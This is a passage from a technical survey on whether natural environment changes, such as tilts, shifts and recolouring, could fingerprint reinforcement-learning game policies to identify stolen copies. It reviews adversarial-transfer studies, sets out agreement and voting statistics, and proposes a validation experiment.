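All three fingerprints require other models for comparison. NaturalFinger used eight stand-ins for copies and eight independent models, and analytical fingerprinting used six of each. With FBI, the owner can choose the photographs using only the original model, but still needs unrelated models to set a threshold that limits false accusations.

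## Could a change of environment identify a policy?

Unmodified photographs can be used to identify which classifier a disguised copy came from, so an ordinary change of scene might likewise identify the source of a copied policy. Tekgul and Asokan proposed this at the end of the FLARE paper, but as of December 2026 no test of it appears to have been published, so the assessment below relies on related experiments. They suggest that the idea could work on lightly modified copies, provided the judge compares which wrong actions two policies take rather than how many points they lose. A thief could probably defeat it by retraining the copy on varied scenes.

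### The proposal

Tekgul and Asokan suggest that an owner could identify a policy by the same weakness to environment changes that an attacker would exploit, provided that only the policy and copies derived from it share that weakness. They offer no evidence that natural changes can meet this condition.

Elsewhere, the paper cites Korkmaz's 2021 work on shared adversarial features as evidence that natural changes disturb adversarially trained policies. That work is an awkward source for the proposal because Korkmaz tested computed perturbations and concluded that different policies have the same weaknesses.

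Wang's 2022 thesis altered its environments with computed masks like FLARE's, so it did not test whether natural changes can identify a policy. Tekgul and Asokan's December 2023 conference talk reports no such test either.

### Weaknesses that many policies share

A change that ruins every policy can't be used to tell them apart. Korkmaz's 2021 experiments show how widely one disturbance can work. Korkmaz computed a harmful direction from a single frame and added it to every frame of another episode, either from the same game or from a different game played by a policy trained for that game.

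The table shows the impact on the score, averaged over ten episodes, and includes random noise of the same size for comparison. "Ordinary" directions come from the Carlini–Wagner method, and "sparse" ones from the variant that concentrates the change in fewer pixels.

| Game played | Sparse, same game | Sparse, another game | Ordinary, same game | Ordinary, another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
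| BankHeist | 0.764 | 0.496 | 0.118 | 0.022 | 0.078 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.956 | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| JamesBond | 0.612 | 0.910 | 0.019 | 0.304 | 0.038 |
| Pong | 1.000 | 0.946 | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.045 |
| RoadRunner | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.649 | 0.919 | 0.027 |
| TimePilot | 0.517 | 0.312 | 0.228 | 0.017 | 0.031 |

Sparse directions from another game did far more damage than noise in all six games. In JamesBond, they did more damage than a direction computed in JamesBond itself. Ordinary directions transferred less reliably, and in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot they did no more damage than noise. Korkmaz doesn't name the source game for each of these figures. If it was always the most harmful of the other five, typical transfer would be weaker than reported.

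*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz's summary of the same work, adds that the visual similarity of two games did not predict how well directions transferred between them. An owner therefore couldn't assume that a disturbance is specific to a policy just because it depends on how one game looks.

Directions also transferred between training methods. Directions computed on standard policies ruined adversarially trained policies in Pong and BankHeist, and had an impact of 0.397 in RoadRunner. A direction from a standard CrazyClimber policy harmed the RoadRunner policy more, with an impact of 0.546. In Pong, Korkmaz computed a direction on one version of Double DQN and applied it to four versions, including the original. All four lost every point. When the direction came from another game, the impact was still between 0.966 and 0.995.

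Korkmaz concludes that these weaknesses come from the training environment and not from particular states, algorithms or network designs. If natural changes behave the same way, they will be a poor way to identify a policy. But Korkmaz's 2024 paper reports that robust training gives policies "disjoint unstable directions" compared with standard training. Both findings can be true, because a direction may harm two policies even if neither is most sensitive to it.

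### Evidence that policies differ

Huang and colleagues found weaker transfer in 2017, especially between training algorithms. They compared up to three of the best policies for each combination of game and algorithm. In most games, transfer between algorithms could still lower scores significantly.

Perturbations that change a few pixels by large amounts were an exception. In most cases, they worked almost as well on other algorithms as on the one they were made for. For example, a fake ball in Pong would probably mislead any policy that follows the ball. Natural changes that hide or imitate an important object may likewise affect every competent policy, so they are unlikely to identify a particular one.

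*Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017) found that more than 70% of the perturbations computed on one DQN also affected a second. But both networks learned from the same recorded experience, so they were less independent than policies from rival companies would be.

Adversarial states can also transfer better in one direction than the other. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) compares policies that different algorithms produced for the same simulated robots. On a hopping robot, 98% of the adversarial states found for the PPO policy also worked on the A2C policy, but only 13% of those found for the A2C policy worked on the PPO policy. On the HalfCheetah running robot, the states found for one policy rarely worked on any other, as a fingerprint requires. On a four-legged robot, however, one policy's adversarial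 states worked on every other policy at least 78% of the time. Identifying weaknesses may therefore exist in only some policies.

A drop in score may not even distinguish a copy of a policy from one trained independently. In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) attacked Atari agents with perturbations computed on substitute networks. Perturbations from a network trained to imitate the agent's actions were about as effective as those from an agent trained independently for the same game. A third substitute was trained without actions or rewards to predict only the next frame. Its perturbations also harmed the agents, and in Breakout they did about as much damage as the others. Part of an agent's sensitivity therefore seems to come from the moving objects that any network for that game has to process.

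### The same loss through different mistakes

None of this evidence rules out identifying a policy by how it responds to a change, because two policies can lose the same number of points by making different mistakes. A simple model from Korkmaz's 2021 paper shows how. Suppose a policy has a list of weights for each action, scores the action by multiplying each pixel value in a frame by its weight and adding up the results, and takes the action with the highest score. Adding a large enough multiple of the weights for action b to every frame makes the policy choose b every time, as long as the lists for different actions are not too similar. A random change of the same size does little, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it is nearly at right angles to every list.

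Now suppose a second policy has its own weights, u. When the disturbance for action b of the original policy is added with strength ε, the second policy's score for an action a becomes

$$\langle u_a,\;s+\epsilon w_b\rangle=\langle u_a,s\rangle+\epsilon\,\langle u_a,w_b\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists item by item and adding the results. If the second policy's weights for b resemble the original's, it will also choose b. If its weights for some other action c are the closest match, it will fail by choosing c. If none of its lists of weights resembles the original's for b, it will play normally. Real policies are not linear, but the model shows why two policies can both lose points without choosing the same wrong action.

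Korkmaz recorded which actions the disturbed policies took. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changes were to a single action. The share was 38% in BankHeist, 35% in JamesBond and 19% in TimePilot. In RoadRunner, 28% of the changes were to one of two actions that move the player left, whereas an even spread over the game's 18 actions would have given 11%. A disturbance can therefore push a policy towards a consistent mistake. Korkmaz did not test whether separately trained policies for the same game make the same mistake.

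The closest measurement comes from Tekgul and Asokan's simulation of false ownership claims. The table gives the average action agreement between the accuser's policy and other independent policies trained by the same algorithm.

| Game | A2C | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| MsPacman | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Random choices among four actions would give an agreement of 0.25. The figure of 0.01 is probably a misprint for a slightly higher number, since about one mask in ten reached 0.5. Only the PPO policies in Pong agreed much more often than chance. This is encouraging for the proposal, because the masks mostly did not push independent policies to the same wrong action, even though nobody had selected the masks to avoid that.

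A natural change might be less specific to one policy, however. The owner can adjust thousands of pixel values in a mask to suit a policy, but only the angle of a tilt. Adding a shift and a change of brightness still leaves few settings. Inkawhich and colleagues found that perturbations refined over several steps transferred less well than expected, and suggested that the extra refinement had tailored them to their source. If so, changes with few settings may be harder to tailor to a single policy.

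### Choosing the changes

The owner needs changes under which the original policy agrees with its derived copies but not with independent policies. Let AA again be the action agreement, V the original, C a derived copy and I an independent policy. The margin of a change c is

$$M(c)=\min_C AA_c(V,C)-\max_I AA_c(V,I)$$

The minimum and maximum make this a demanding measure, since one unrecognised copy or one similar independent policy is enough to lower it. But a large margin doesn't show that the change is useful, because policies may already be easy to tell apart in normal play. The owner should therefore subtract the margin on unaltered observations:

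$$G(c)=M(c)-M(0)$$

The table shows how this works with invented figures.

| Observations | Lowest agreement with a copy | Highest agreement with an independent policy | Margin | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | – |
| Slight tilt | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Almost black screen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.25 |

The tilt helps identify a policy because it lowers agreement with independent policies much more than it lowers agreement with the copies. The almost black screen is useless for this because every policy does the same thing on it.

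Whether a suspect policy is judged stolen should depend on its agreement with the original under the chosen changes, not on how much that agreement rises from its ordinary level. An exact copy agrees with the original on every frame with or without the change, so its rise is zero. An independent policy whose agreement goes from 0.70 to 0.80 has a rise of 0.10 and would look more suspicious than the copy. The rise is still useful for choosing which changes to use.

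Mild changes are also a problem, because if a tilt alters the original's action on only 20% of frames, most of the remaining agreement may come from both policies making ordinary good moves. The judge can avoid this by counting only the frames where the change altered the original's action.

As in FLARE, the judge can compare both policies on the frames the suspect encounters. If the change is an image filter, the judge can also remove it and see what each policy would have done on the unaltered frame. If the change moves an object or introduces a new opponent, there is no unaltered version of the same moment, so the judge needs separate episodes of normal play for comparison.

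Changes to the dynamics look less promising, because a policy can fail under them without choosing any new actions. Such a change could help only if it took the agent into unfamiliar positions where different policies choose different actions.

### Policies that repeat one action

High agreement can be misleading if a change makes a policy repeat one action. Suppose two independent policies each repeat one of six equally likely actions. One such pair in six will agree on every frame, and the rest will never agree. The average agreement over many pairs is only 0.17, which makes false matches look unlikely, but a judge who required 50% agreement would wrongly match one pair in six. Extending the test from 40 frames to 4,000 wouldn't help, because each policy still makes only one independent choice.

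The risk is greater if policies tend to collapse to the same action. Suppose half of them always stay still and the rest are spread evenly over the other five actions. The chance that two policies match is

$$0.5^2+5\times0.1^2=0.30$$

A judge can correct for this by comparing the observed agreement A with the agreement E that would arise by chance from how often each policy uses each action:

$$K=\frac{A-E}{1-E},\qquad E=\sum_a p_V(a)\,p_S(a)$$

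Here p is the share of frames on which the original, V, or the suspect, S, chooses action a. If both policies move up on half of the frames and down on the other half, E is 0.5, so an observed agreement, A, of 0.9 gives a K of 0.8. If both always move up, A and E are both 1 and K is undefined, so the judge should discard the test. This loses a little evidence, since a copy is slightly more likely to match on one action, but it prevents a long run of identical moves from counting as many separate matches.

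### Counting votes

Using several changes makes a chance match less likely, provided their results are independent. With FLARE's rule of at least six matches out of ten, the earlier calculation for its masks gives these results.

| Chance of a false match per change | Chance of a false accusation |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00015 |
| 1/6 | 0.0024 |
| 0.40 | 0.17 |

With a false-match rate of 0.1, voting would wrongly flag about one in 6,800 non-target policies. At 0.4, it would wrongly flag about one in six, so voting cannot make identification reliable when the changes often produce accidental matches.

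Shared weaknesses violate the assumption that matches are independent. A policy that relies on exact screen positions may respond in the same way to a tilt, a shift and a change of perspective, so three matches could reflect a single similarity. Suppose one independent policy in 20 shares the original policy's main weakness and matches the original on 90% of the changes. The other 19 match it on about 6%, which keeps the average false-match rate at 10%. Almost every policy in the similar group would reach six matches, so the overall rate of false accusations would be about 5%, roughly 340 times the rate in the first row of the table, although the average false-match rate is the same.

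*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) recommends making a language model's fingerprints independent of one another. The owner of a policy could similarly choose changes that exploit different weaknesses, such as one tilt, one change of colour and one unusual opponent, instead of ten angles of tilt. The owner would still have to test on real policies whether these changes are independent, because a neural network's weaknesses may not follow these categories.

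### Possible advantages

A tilted camera or a moved object can look like an ordinary event, which would make it harder for a thief to program a stolen policy to behave differently during a test. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* also recommends making fingerprint queries indistinguishable from those of normal users. The change has to look realistic, though, because a detector might flag an obvious tilt. A thief who knows the method could also watch for the likely changes.

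The judge might also avoid tampering with the image. Turning a lamp or moving a box, unlike adding FLARE's mask, requires no access to the frames between the camera and the policy. Measuring the reaction is harder, because the judge still needs the suspect's observations to give to the original. A separate camera would show the scene from another angle, which could itself change the original's actions.

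A natural fingerprint could also survive some defences that remove a mask. Adversarial training, for example, let a stolen Pong policy evade FLARE but often fails to protect policies against tilts and shifts. But the retrained copy might react differently from the original. It could lose every game on a tilted screen while choosing different wrong actions.

### How a thief could defeat it

Retraining on varied environments is the most serious threat. A thief who expects a test with tilted screens can train the copy on many tilts until it plays normally. The thief only needs to know a range that includes the test's angle. Unlike acting at random, this retraining needn't make the product worse, and it could make it more useful to customers.

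The owner could test angles outside that range, since robustness often doesn't extend far beyond the training conditions. But larger changes are more likely to make every policy fail, so the reactions would be less specific to the owner's policy. The owner could also use rare combinations, such as an unusual layout with a particular colour of lighting. A thief couldn't easily cover all of these in training, but the copy may not keep the original's reaction to them.

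As with FLARE's masks, imitation could lose the fingerprint because recordings of normal play don't include the original's reactions to changed scenes. The similar damage from imitators and independent agents in Inkawhich and colleagues' experiments is consistent with this, although they measured scores, not wrong actions. A thief who submits unusual inputs to the original might copy more of its reactions. *Stealthy Imitation* shows that someone can steal a policy without access to its environment or knowledge of its normal range of inputs. Such a thief has to search for suitable inputs, so the copy may also learn how the original behaves outside normal play.

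The judge also needs enough control over the setting to repeat the test. In a video game, the judge could run the suspect policy on altered screens. A household robot would have to be tested in a laboratory or a prepared room. For a car, some of the most revealing changes might be too dangerous to make on a road, and a simulator would work only if the manufacturer allowed the policy to run in it.

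A dishonest owner could abuse this method too. Korkmaz describes natural high-sensitivity directions as abundant, so the owner could pick the ones that push most policies into the same mistake. As with FLARE, the judge would need advance registration and checks on independent policies.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Pong with PPO would be a good starting point, because Tekgul and Asokan found unusually high agreement between independent policies there. If natural changes cannot separate those policies, the method has a serious limitation. Testing DQN policies in Pong, and both DQN and PPO policies in MsPacman, would then show how far the result applies.

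Researchers could train 10 original policies, 20 independent policies for choosing the changes, and 300 more for the final test. All 330 should use the same algorithm, network design and training settings, but start from different random weights and learn from separate experience. FLARE did not test new policies trained in the same way as the original. A second group, trained with different settings, would represent competitors who developed their own training method.

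Each original would need several derived copies:

- fine-tuned copies, with training continued for different lengths of time
- pruned copies
- copies retrained against small perturbations
- copies retrained on tilted, shifted and recoloured screens
- imitations trained on different amounts of recorded play

The researchers should keep only copies that retain at least 90% of the original's score, since a thief would have little use for the rest. They could train the imitations on 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 demonstrations, as *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) did. That paper proposes computing perturbations on an imitation and applying them to the original. The researchers would instead use the original to choose environment changes, then test whether the imitation reacts in the same way.

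Before looking at any policy, they should choose a list of possible changes, such as small tilts, shifts, changes of colour and opponents that sometimes stop moving. For each original, they would use the 20 independent policies and some of the copies to select ten changes from the list and set the threshold for a match. They would then test the remaining copies and the 300 new policies without changing these choices. Some types of copy should appear only in this final test, because a real thief may use a method that the owner did not expect.

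Each of the 300 new policies would face the changes chosen for one original, with 30 policies assigned to each. If none of them gets six or more matches, the researchers can be 95% confident that the rate of false accusations is below about 1%, since

$$0.99^{300}\approx0.05$$

This calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, so researchers should also report the results for each original policy separately. By the same calculation, FLARE's 90 comparisons without a false accusation rule out only false accusation rates above about 3.3%, and those comparisons were not independent because they reused the same policies.

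The experiment needs three controls. Unaltered frames would show whether normal play already identifies the copies. Random noise that changes the original policy's action as often as the natural change does would show whether using a natural change matters. FLARE's masks, tested on the same policies, would show whether natural changes identify copies better than computed ones.

A reasonable target would be to recognise 95% of useful copies while wrongly flagging at most 1% of independent policies as copies. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* includes a harder test that would also suit this experiment, in which an attacker fine-tunes the policy directly against the verification method while trying to preserve the policy's performance.

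If the method recognised fine-tuned copies but missed those retrained on varied screens, it would work only against thieves who skipped such retraining. If it missed imitations, an owner could still use it to detect theft of the network itself. But if new independent policies matched the originals about as often as the copies did, or if unaltered frames identified the copies equally well, there would be no reason to change the environment.
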